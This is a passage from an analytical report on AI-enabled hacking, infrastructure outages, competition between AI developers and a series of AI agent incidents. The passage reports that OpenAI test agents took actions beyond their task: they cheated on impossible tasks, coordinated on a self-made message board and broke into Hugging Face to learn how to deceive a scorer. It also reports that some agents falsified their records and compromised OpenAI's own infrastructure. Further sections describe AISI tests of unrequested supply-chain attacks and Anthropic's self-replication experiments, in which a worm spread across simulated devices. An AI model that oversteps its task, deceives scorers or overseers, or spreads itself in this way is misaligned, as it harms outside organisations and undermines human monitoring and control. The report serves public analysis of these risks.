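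Going by Garrity's figures, the flaws also seem less serious than they first appeared. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude called 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers called only 51.3 per cent high or critical. But somebody had fixed 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them, so other people can evidently find the same flaws, and some of those people will be attackers.

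In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, on his blog Schneier on Security, the security writer Bruce Schneier complains that Anthropic withholds the details outsiders would need to check its claims, and denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. If he is right about Mythos, Anthropic overstated the special danger of this one model, but defenders also had a shorter head start than the company believed.

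A patch protects equipment only once operators install it. The trade magazine POWER says that equipment in substations and power stations often needs a planned shutdown, the manufacturer's help and a regulator's approval before operators can update it. The magazine puts the delay at months or years but gives no data. Systems such as exploit_agent, which work from published patches, can be used for attacks in the meantime.

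### Ordinary controls against fast attacks

Marcus Hutchins, who stopped WannaCry in 2017, thinks the industry worries too much about AI and too little about ordinary precautions. In *Machine Speed is a lie*, on his blog MalwareTech, he points out that attacks were extremely fast long before AI. In 2003 the number of machines infected by the SQL Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached almost every vulnerable machine in under ten minutes. The time criminals take to move from the first machine they control to another had also been falling steadily for years. It averaged 29 minutes in 2025, according to CrowdStrike.

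An organisation that needs a meeting before it disconnects a machine cannot react in 29 minutes. Hutchins therefore recommends controls that do not depend on people reacting in time. An organisation can store login details where malicious software cannot reach them, give every machine a different administrator password, and stop machines from connecting to one another unless they need to. It can also disconnect a machine automatically when it shows unmistakable signs of an intruder. These measures remove the attacker's route, so moving faster does not help the attacker. They still work after an attacker has used a zero-day to get onto one machine, because that is only the start of an attack.

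This is good advice, and it should reassure anyone who thinks a fast AI attacker is unstoppable in principle. Part of the supporting evidence is out of date, though. Hutchins cites Mythos Preview's frequent failures on an undefended network in April 2026, and estimates the cost at $8,000 to $42,000 per success. GPT-6.2 Astra has since succeeded far more cheaply on a network with some controls of the kind he recommends, although a misconfigured router helped it get past some of them.

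Hutchins also writes mainly about company networks, while owners of industrial equipment cannot always disconnect a machine that is running a pump. Above all, he believes that attackers were already winning before AI because organisations neglected the basics. The WannaCry worm, for example, exploited a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. His argument shows that defence is affordable, but it gives little reason to think that the average waterworks has it in place.

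### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, a series of failures in the United States made many people suspect an attack. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, instead attributed the failures to organisations patching and upgrading vulnerable old systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026). Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, blamed pressure to fix the flaws AI was finding, often all at once. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cyber official, suspected the same cause for the outage at the NSA, according to Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*.

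The causes that emerged fit this explanation poorly, except at the NSA.

| Organisation | What failed | Reported cause | Fit with hurried patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 12 November | Email, Teams and other services worldwide for about a day | A defect in a fix from July, a shift in traffic, and about 14% of server capacity offline | Poor: the fix had run for over three months |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), 13 November | Nearly all departing US flights for about five hours | Faulty installation of a new router | Poor: technicians were replacing an old copper line |
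| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | Delayed transactions | A software bug | Unclear |
| NSA, 17 November | A classified internal network | Scheduled maintenance; patching, according to Clayton | Good, if Clayton is right |

Microsoft's outage resulted from a combination of events that were harmless separately. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that the company introduced the July fix gradually over several weeks, but its tests missed the defect because they used less powerful servers. When traffic moved to a group of servers that was already short of capacity, some stopped responding. The system passed their work to others, which then failed too. At the worst point, more than 80 per cent of these servers in North America were unresponsive, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and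 the use of AI tools as causes.

The FAA's failure began at a remote site in Arkansas. WHDH's *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* reports testimony that a technician failed to install the router in October, then tried again on 13 November and forced the installation through, unaware that the fibre line was faulty. Messages then flooded the network and disrupted radar and communications at 17 of the 22 regional control centres. The failure disrupted more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*. L3Harris, the contractor, blames incompatibility between two types of router, while the manufacturer says its device worked as configured. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* notes that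 the FAA's own finding is preliminary.

None of the organisations reported evidence of an attack. WSOC-TV's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) mentions a breach of an unclassified CIA system in the same period, but nobody has connected it to the outages. T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, called it "statistically improbable" that so many failures in a week were pure coincidence. Herbert Lin of Stanford University thought a common cause very unlikely but could not exclude one. Marlin did not say how many large organisations have outages in an ordinary week, and his claim can't be assessed without that figure. After the flights stopped, journalists also had more reason to report problems at Apple and Marriott that would normally have got little attention.

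Marcus Rogers of Purdue University asked how much easier it would be to cause this much disruption deliberately, if small errors can do it. One device in Arkansas disrupted most of the country's regional control centres, so parts of the system are clearly fragile. But an attacker would first have to reach such a device and know what it could do. Flights also resumed the same evening, after engineers isolated two sites.

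Hurried patching is still a danger even if it caused few of these outages. The same senator's *Warner Statement on Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) had urged industry in April to patch faster. Operators have to weigh the risk that somebody might exploit a known flaw against the risk that an update might stop the service. A power company that delays an update may be making a sensible decision for its customers that week while leaving an opening for Volt Typhoon.

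### Recovery

Microsoft needed about a day to recover, even with some of the world's best engineers and no attacker working against it. Staff had to take each failed server out of service, restart it, apply the repair, restart it again and return it to use. An attacker still inside the network could have undone that work or made the engineers afraid to reconnect anything.

Operating equipment by hand can greatly shorten an outage, as it did in Ukraine in 2015. But this requires manual controls and staff who know how to use them, and a company that has automated a plant and cut its workforce may have neither. Restoring a bank's records by hand is almost impossible.

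Physical damage is a harder problem. Crews may restore power to most customers within days or weeks if the region has enough spare transformers to replace those an attack destroys. Otherwise, some customers have to wait for new ones to be manufactured. The number of suitable spares could therefore affect the length of the worst blackouts more than any improvement in detecting intruders.

CSIS is mainly concerned with who would be in charge. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would coordinate the American response, but it has no clear power to direct other government bodies. Private companies own most of the infrastructure and, with some exceptions, do not have to cooperate. Faulhaber thinks the government has handled even smaller cyberattacks poorly. He wants a physical operations centre where officials could meet, since an attack might also take down their communication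 networks.

CISA has also lost nearly a third of its staff since January 2025, according to *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office. The Record reports that half of CISA's ten regional directors were serving temporarily, but that the agency was hiring more than 300 people. In a letter to state governors, Warner's office (2026) claimed that any infrastructure operator would admit that "we are in bad shape". Warner is an opposition politician asking for money, so the claim is weak evidence of how operators see their position.

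CSIS's five main recommendations cover coordination between agencies, emergency leadership, communication with companies and states, shared intelligence, and defensive AI. These measures could help officials notice an attack sooner and agree on a response, but none would provide spare transformers or train people to run a plant by hand.

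## Whether developers are racing, and what it does to safety

Spare transformers and manual controls take a long time to put in place, so the risk from hacking depends partly on how soon attackers get better AI, which is largely up to the companies building it. The race argument begins with the claims that these companies compete to build the most capable systems and that competition makes them less careful. The first claim is easy to accept. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November 2026, even defends competition as a source of progress and a way to prevent a concentration of power. The effect of competition on safety is harder to establish.

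### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, listed levels of capability and the safeguards that each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to stop developing and deploying its models if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place before the models reached that level. A new version removed this promise in February 2026.

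Anthropic gave competition as a reason for loosening its safety policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* cites a company statement that also mentions a lack of effective regulation. A company that simply wants more freedom could use its rivals as an excuse, but the excuse only works if waiting would have hurt Anthropic. This is therefore still the most direct evidence that competition has weakened a safety policy at a leading developer.

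Anthropic removed the central promise of its Responsible Scaling Policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), less than two and a half years after the first version, which the changelog dates to September 2023. In a LessWrong discussion of the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Other voluntary promises by AI companies therefore deserve less trust.

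GovAI points out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, so competition removed only a restraint on what the company might do later. However, one of the measures that became just a recommendation to the whole industry was RAND's Security Level 4, a standard for protecting AI models from theft by attackers such as North Korea and Iran.

### What the pauses cost

When Anthropic dropped its promise, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind were suggesting that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor. Companies later did slow down alone, but only briefly. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work in the summer of 2026. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that in September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them accessed the internet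 without authorisation, and that OpenAI says the pause hurt its competitive position. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

A company that withholds a new product gives up sales, so these decisions are more convincing than a statement of good intentions. But OpenAI stayed in the competition. A 6 November headline on the site hosting Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) announces the launch of GPT-6 Cyber, a model rated "Critical" for hacking. By 1 December, AISI had tested an even newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

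Anthropic followed on 30 November. It had put off pre-training its next model, the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision. That makes it more reassuring than OpenAI's pause in September, because a company that stops only after something goes wrong is relying on the first failure being small.

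Amodei calls the delay of at least six weeks substantial because the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead China by more than six to 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, including some of its senior technical leaders, which takes them away from other work even if the delay turns out to be short.

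Other details make the sacrifice look smaller. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents the company's steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. A slower pace may even help the developers' finances. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制* relays an argument by Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, that each new model costs more than the last, so investors can more easily see a path to profit if companies stop spending billions on an endless race.

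Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. This is poor evidence that investors liked the delay, because on the same day a broker recommended the shares and the company joined a major stock index. But investors evidently didn't see a six-week delay as a disaster. Anthropic had also finished raising about $81 billion in its share offering 11 days earlier, so it was not short of money.

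While Amodei was calling for a slower pace in September, Anthropic kept training new models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. Amodei had written that pacing does not mean halting training, so this doesn't contradict him, but the company is moving faster than its public releases suggest.

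None of these pauses appears to have lasted long enough for a company to lose its place. They show that developers will give up a few weeks despite competition, which is more than a simple version of the race argument would imply. Nobody has yet seen what a leading company does when waiting would let a rival overtake it, which is when safety should suffer if the argument is right.

### Attempts to slow down together

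A joint slowdown would avoid that problem, at least among the companies that took part. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the mood to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. Siegler conceded that the AI companies had no formal agreement. Drivers obey the flag because officials enforce it on everyone, but AI companies have no equivalent officials to enforce a slowdown.

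Some of the pressure for an agreement came from inside the companies. Employees of leading developers called for a slower pace in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei later took up the phrase. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* includes a list of uses for the extra time, among them better methods for seeing what happens inside a model, well-funded independent auditors and stronger means of control. Employees who own shares could lose money from a slowdown, so their support is somewhat better evidence of real concern than a chief executive's.

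Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in September that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Antitrust law is one obstacle, because a court might treat competitors that agree to develop their products more slowly as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. Amodei wants governments to grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*

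OpenAI published a proposal a few hours after Anthropic announced the delay. It would limit how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence, and raise the limit only as developers prove that their safeguards work. OpenAI suggests measuring intelligence by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their scores are hard to compare. The proposal also leaves out what governments should do and what would happen to a company that broke the limit. Without those parts, it can't protect careful companies from reckless ones, although OpenAI wants common standards to do this.

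Amodei asks for a law, but Anthropic's lobbying has not always matched his essays. In October 2026 a draft bill that the company was promoting in Congress became public. One of its main lobbyists then promised to revise the draft, including the part on whether federal rules would override state ones, according to the Chinese edition of UA.News. In November Amodei wrote that federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. He may have changed his mind on his own or in response to criticism of the draft.

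Governments have done more to encourage caution than to require it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's September call for a slowdown, but President Trump opposed it, as did Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, a chipmaker that earns less if developers train fewer models. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September, recommends steps similar to Amodei's plan for outside evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so a company under pressure could abandon it as Anthropic abandoned its promise.

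The United States and China have also agreed to discuss AI and to set up a hotline for reporting incidents. The hotline could keep either country from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, which would reduce the risk of an accidental war, but it doesn't limit what either country builds. Any agreement that did would have to deal with secret cheating, and Amodei wants the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while the two sides talk. The two governments are therefore still competing, although they have started to manage some of the consequences.

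American policy could change soon. Lotz reported in late November that calls for new restrictions were growing as the balance of power in Washington was about to shift.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Competition matters more when progress is fast. Developers now use AI to help with the research behind their next models, so each generation can help produce its successor sooner.

Without more people or computers, this loop keeps accelerating only if AI speeds up research by more than the difficulty of building each new generation grows. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months to build and each new generation doubles the speed of research. The second then takes six months and the third takes three, so in theory any number of generations fits into two years. If each generation is also twice as hard to build as the last, the faster research only offsets the extra difficulty, and every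 generation takes 12 months. Cunningham and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

By Anthropic's own index, Claude led less than 1 per cent of the company's AI research in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the research as a whole would go only about 35 per cent faster. Any larger gain would have to come from AI helping people with the work they still lead.

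The best outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed staff and examined results from unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough guess that about 80 per cent of the acceleration came from using AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

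| Source of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August 2026 | Faster, but less than 2 times |
| Anthropic's document on its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 times |
| METR, from Anthropic's benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR, with other reasonable ways of analysing those scores | 1.1–2.9 times |
| METR, counting all developers' models | 1.4 times |
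| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, possibly 1.3 or 3 |

The lower figure for all developers comes from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR offers two explanations for why it is lower. Earlier scores may have understated how good Anthropic's models were, making their recent improvement look too large, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. The benchmarks also contain tasks that are easy to check, and progress may be faster on these than on everything else.

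In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had not yet doubled its pace, but its private finding was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97, trivially below two, from one of the indicators in the private version. A reader of the public version would have been more reassured than the company was.

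Employees' own estimates are much higher. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered quickly and one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. The gap between 12 and 2 is a good reason to distrust claims about AI research that rest only on what staff say.

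METR's report also has a serious weakness, because Anthropic used its right to remove confidential information to take out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Both reasons are believable, and a race makes both stronger. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement on the question whose answer would best show how dangerous the race has become.

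A doubled pace is compatible with the view of Cunningham and colleagues, because AI could make research twice as fast and then stop adding speed if the remaining problems are harder. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more alarmed, and writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts AI that improves itself without human help less than a year away. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study. People still direct the work, and one year of faster progress is too short a record to show whether the acceleration will continue.

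Anthropic has started an experiment aimed at this loop. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable. If such models arrived about six weeks apart, as three roughly did between July and October, the company could not use its newest model for this research about a third of the time. It could still use the previous one, so the research would slow by much less than a third. Amodei's proposed law would make the wait 60 to 90 days.

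### How a race raises the risk from hacking

Faster progress gives defenders less time. Open-source programmers had already fallen far behind in fixing the flaws that Project Glasswing was finding, and AI can do little to speed up the planned shutdowns and regulatory approvals that power companies often need before an update. If AI's hacking ability improves twice as fast as before, attackers will have in six months what defenders expected them to have in a year. Hacking may well be one of AI's faster-improving skills, because a computer can easily check whether a break-in worked.

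AI hacking ability also spreads beyond the companies that can supervise its use. AISI found that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones at hacking. A company trailing in a race has a reason to give its model away, since this can win users who would otherwise choose a better one. This also helps attackers, and those using ARTEX already favoured DeepSeek's cheap models.

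A slowdown by the leaders alone might therefore help defenders less than it seems. If open-weight developers kept working at full speed during a six-week delay, their lag would shrink from 4 to 7 months to about 2.5 to 5.5 months. Defenders would have less time with the better models before attackers got something similar. The followers would probably slow down a little too, because they learn from the leaders. Anthropic evidently believes that followers learn this way, since otherwise it would have had less reason to censor METR's report.

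Theft could remove the lag. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, could run it without the developer's refusals or monitoring. The thief might get an unreleased model that is better than anything defenders could buy. In a closer race, a rival state gains more by stealing a model, and a developer loses more by spending months on security.

Amodei's delay is partly meant to improve Anthropic's security. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur describes restricted computing clusters that make theft harder and reports that the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Many may have been minor, but Amodei thinks the number is typical of what AI is uncovering across the industry. If he is right, other developers have similar vulnerabilities, and some may not have spent six weeks looking for them.

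Competition helps defence in some ways, because developers compete to sell models that find and repair flaws, such as the one Mozilla used on Firefox. Amodei makes a broader claim, that a leading company can pull its rivals towards better safety practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's lead also pulls them towards superintelligence. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company can also set a good example from second place, though less powerfully. If so, the leader's influence on safety has to make up for the speed it adds. For hacking, that would mean rivals copying the leader's protection against theft at least as quickly as they copy its models.

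## AI agents that attacked without being told to

A model that is protected from thieves can still attack someone. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) also lists Meta among the developers whose agents hacked their way onto the open internet. Before these incidents, arguments about loss of control had relied mostly on theory and artificial tests.

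### The attack on Hugging Face

The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It is based on six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand transcripts of the agents' work. OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but it could remove confidential information from their report.

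On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent had to use a particular flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given those tasks often looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some of these agents found a way to reach one another. One agent set up a message board. About 1,200 agents used it, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July.

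Within hours the agents worked out how to produce the hidden data without using the flaw. But they expected an automated scorer to read the record of each run and reject any answer obtained the wrong way. They were mistaken, yet hundreds of them spent the next few days looking for ways to deceive the scorer. They targeted Hugging Face to look for details of how the scorer worked. On 11 July they got into the company's servers and began moving through its systems, with about 700 agents taking part.

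The agents divided up the work, and one issued about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents that had nearly used up their budgets agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the results. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a very long run. Amodei called the swarm a "fanatically devoted collective". That describes the agents that agreed to those experiments fairly well, but the group sometimes coordinated badly and fell into conflict.

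More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew soon joined in. In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined anyway because they thought the research would be useful and were inclined to help their "peers". At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused. Since most of the others knew they were overstepping, clearer instructions about the limits of the task might not have stopped them.

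By the morning of 12 July many of the runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator the investigators identified. The break-in had also produced little that helped with the scorer, and activity fell sharply. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found out only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

Control is lost, in the broad sense, only if people cannot readily stop the system. OpenAI could presumably have stopped these agents at any time if it had known what they were doing, so the incident was mainly a failure of monitoring. There were some signs of a more serious problem, because agents had disguised their actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated. The falsification was small in scale, and the agents' stated purpose was to fool the scorer rather than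 people, though a false record can also mislead a human investigator.

Agents later also compromised some of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which the investigation did not cover. This may matter more for loss of control than the attack on Hugging Face, because an agent that controls the machines it runs on could interfere with attempts to shut it down.

### Faulty tests, overreach and independent goals

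Anthropic's three break-ins had a simpler explanation, which the company gave on 30 July. Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached the organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April, it said. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic had meant to test hacking, so much of the fault lay in a set-up that let the models reach real targets. But the set-up would explain only part of what happened if a model carried on despite good evidence that its target was real.

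AISI has tested AI agents for overreach. In September it reported that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra had completed a supply-chain attack, which compromises a supplier to reach its customers, in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs. Nobody had requested the attack, and its targets were outside the assigned task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 per cent of runs.

OpenAI's classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous hacking, were off during the test, so the figures do not predict how often the public version of Astra would do this. The difference between the models is more informative, but the figures count only completed attacks, so it could mean either that Astra was more inclined to overstep or that Sol tried about as often and failed more.

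In the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had set some tasks that could not be solved honestly, and the agents tried to pass by means that went far beyond anything the company wanted. Fixing those tasks would have removed most of the reason to cheat, but the agents would still have been willing to attack an outside company when cheating seemed useful.

A system with a goal of its own would be more dangerous, because it might keep going after its task had ended or stopped rewarding it. The closest evidence for such a goal is that some agents sacrificed their own scores for the group, which an agent pursuing only its own score would not do. But the sacrifices all served a shared effort to cheat on one test, and the agents moved on from Hugging Face once it no longer helped with that. Their aim seems to have been short-lived and to have grown out of the test.

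The evidence can't rule out a more lasting motive. Most of the runs were too short to show what the agents would have done with more time, and an agent's written reasoning may not reveal everything that drives it. The investigators found that the agents showed little interest in doctoring that reasoning, which makes it somewhat more believable. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine whether agents in such incidents would have gone further under other conditions, and whether particular training runs had reinforced their behaviour. The answers would help distinguish a bad habit learned in training from a broader willingness to do harm.

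Sabin points out that the safety classifiers were also off when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. This is reassuring about the products companies sell, but developers need to switch off these classifiers to measure what their models can do. Their least restricted models therefore run inside the companies, often before outsiders know the models exist.

### The forecast of an internet takeover

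In September 2026, Amodei argued that a swarm with the same faults as OpenAI's but greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. Because AI was improving so quickly, he worried that such a swarm might be only 6 to 12 months away (March to September 2027) from hijacking the whole internet as a botnet that would be hard to remove. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

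The forecast assumes that models will become much better at hacking while remaining about as badly behaved as they are now. Amodei made it partly to persuade companies to prevent that combination, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since paused some of their work. If what he forecast hasn't happened by September 2027, he may have been wrong about the danger, or the precautions may have worked.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's NCSC, said Amodei's forecast was "not a credible warning". According to Johnson, Martin objected that Amodei did not explain how the swarm would exploit its targets, persist on the internet or escape law enforcement. Martin was right about the omissions, and a forecast this large with so short a deadline needs much more support. But his objection does not show that these gaps can't be filled.

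Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Infecting millions of poorly protected devices would be a takeover in a weak sense, and ordinary criminals have already done that. Gaining control over most of the internet's separate networks would be far harder, since they run on different technology and belong to many organisations. Amodei's estimate of the damage is hard to assess without knowing which kind of takeover he meant.

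Matt Tait, a former security specialist at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, said there was "zero chance" that Anthropic's most capable models could extract themselves and run in the wild, because the best models need "ultraspecialist" machines that are in effect supercomputers. Johnson contrasts this with a claim by Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety. Coxon had said that people could not unplug a frontier model because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers.

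Tait's argument is convincing about home computers and cheap devices. It is weaker about other data centres, which have suitable machines on which a model might steal computing time. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes a study in which the success rate for hacking and replication, from start to finish, rose within 12 months from 6 to 81 per cent for Anthropic's leading models and from zero to 33 per cent for OpenAI's. Those were controlled experiments, and experts told the publication that it was too soon to panic. But a claim of "zero chance" is hard to defend for long when results are changing so fast.

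A swarm can attack without copying itself anywhere. OpenAI's agents ran on computing power that OpenAI supplied. Rob Lee had called this dependence on a provider a leash, but it restrains agents only if someone is monitoring them. In July, OpenAI took more than a week after the break-in to identify its own agents.

### Anthropic's replication experiments

Anthropic answered some of the critics on 12 October. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested whether AI could run on cheap household devices instead of in data centres. Many of these devices are badly secured, and no company could switch off every copy of an AI running on them.

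The researchers concentrated on small open-weight models. A model's size is usually measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how it works. Some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). The researchers split a Google model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android television boxes, each costing about $55. No single box had enough memory for the whole model, but together they could run it slowly. This answers the objection that AI always needs specialised machines, but only for models much weaker than those Tait was discussing.

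A separate experiment tested whether an AI worm could replicate across a simulated network of eight machines that behaved like Android devices. The researchers planted the worm on one machine, and it had to find the others, copy itself to them and get a model working on each. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four out of five trials.

Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. One with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware it tried. Small models also did better when earlier copies left them notes. Their success rate at the set-up task rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. An AI worm could therefore improve as it spread without anyone retraining it.

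None of the models tested was known to be both small enough for these devices and capable enough to finish the whole job. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Chris Canal, who runs the AI testing company EquiStamp, said in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that he would have guessed the summer of 2027. These informed forecasts differ by only about six months, which suggests that the replication forecast is much better supported than Amodei's forecast about the whole internet.

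Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, complained that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". According to Nolan, he noted that the researchers' own software had launched the AI programs, that the programs had explicit orders to spread, and that the target machines required no login. *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026) explains that the researchers deliberately left out the break-in because earlier work had shown that small models could exploit flaws. That is a reasonable way to study one difficult step, but it leaves the success rate of the whole process unknown, because a real worm would have to break in and set itself up each time.

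The explicit orders matter even more for judging loss of control. The experiment shows what a model can do when told to spread, which is evidence about misuse. The Hugging Face attack shows that agents may attack without orders, but those agents did not need to spread to new hardware. Nobody has yet reported a system that spread itself across other people's devices without being told to.

Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied worms since the early 2000s, expects self-replicating models to become real, but he told Engadget that Anthropic had not shown "full propagation". When a model is split across many devices, each holds only a piece of it. He thinks a real AI botnet might put a small coordination tool on each machine that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network. Defenders could look for that connection and possibly cut it off, so the botnet would be less resilient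 than a worm whose copies could each work alone.

Martin replied that getting a small model to work on cheap televisions "does not a security crisis make", and he found "vendor exaggeration" in an otherwise interesting technical paper, according to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026). He is right that the experiments do not amount to a crisis, but they partly answer his earlier complaint, because Anthropic has now described a way for AI to persist without a data centre. The company has not explained how a network of such models would take over the internet or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

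Anthropic filed to go public soon after the post, so it had a reason to attract attention. Canal thought it more likely that the company was worried about recklessness at its rivals. The researchers were more cautious than the headlines. According to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, they wrote that it was uncertain what form replication would take. It might be a slow "digital slime mold" on insecure devices, a strong hacking model that breaks into data centres, or a model that cheats people out of computing credits. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, preferred to treat the post as a hypothetical whose likelihood was "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

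*RepliBench*, an earlier AISI study by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divided autonomous replication into four abilities and tested five frontier models on them. This division helps show how much of the problem Anthropic tested. The study found that the models posed no credible threat of replicating themselves at the time, although they succeeded at many parts of the task.

| Ability in *RepliBench* | Evidence from Anthropic's October experiments |
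|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Little, because the target machines required no login |
| Getting the model's files out | No obstacle for an open-weight model |
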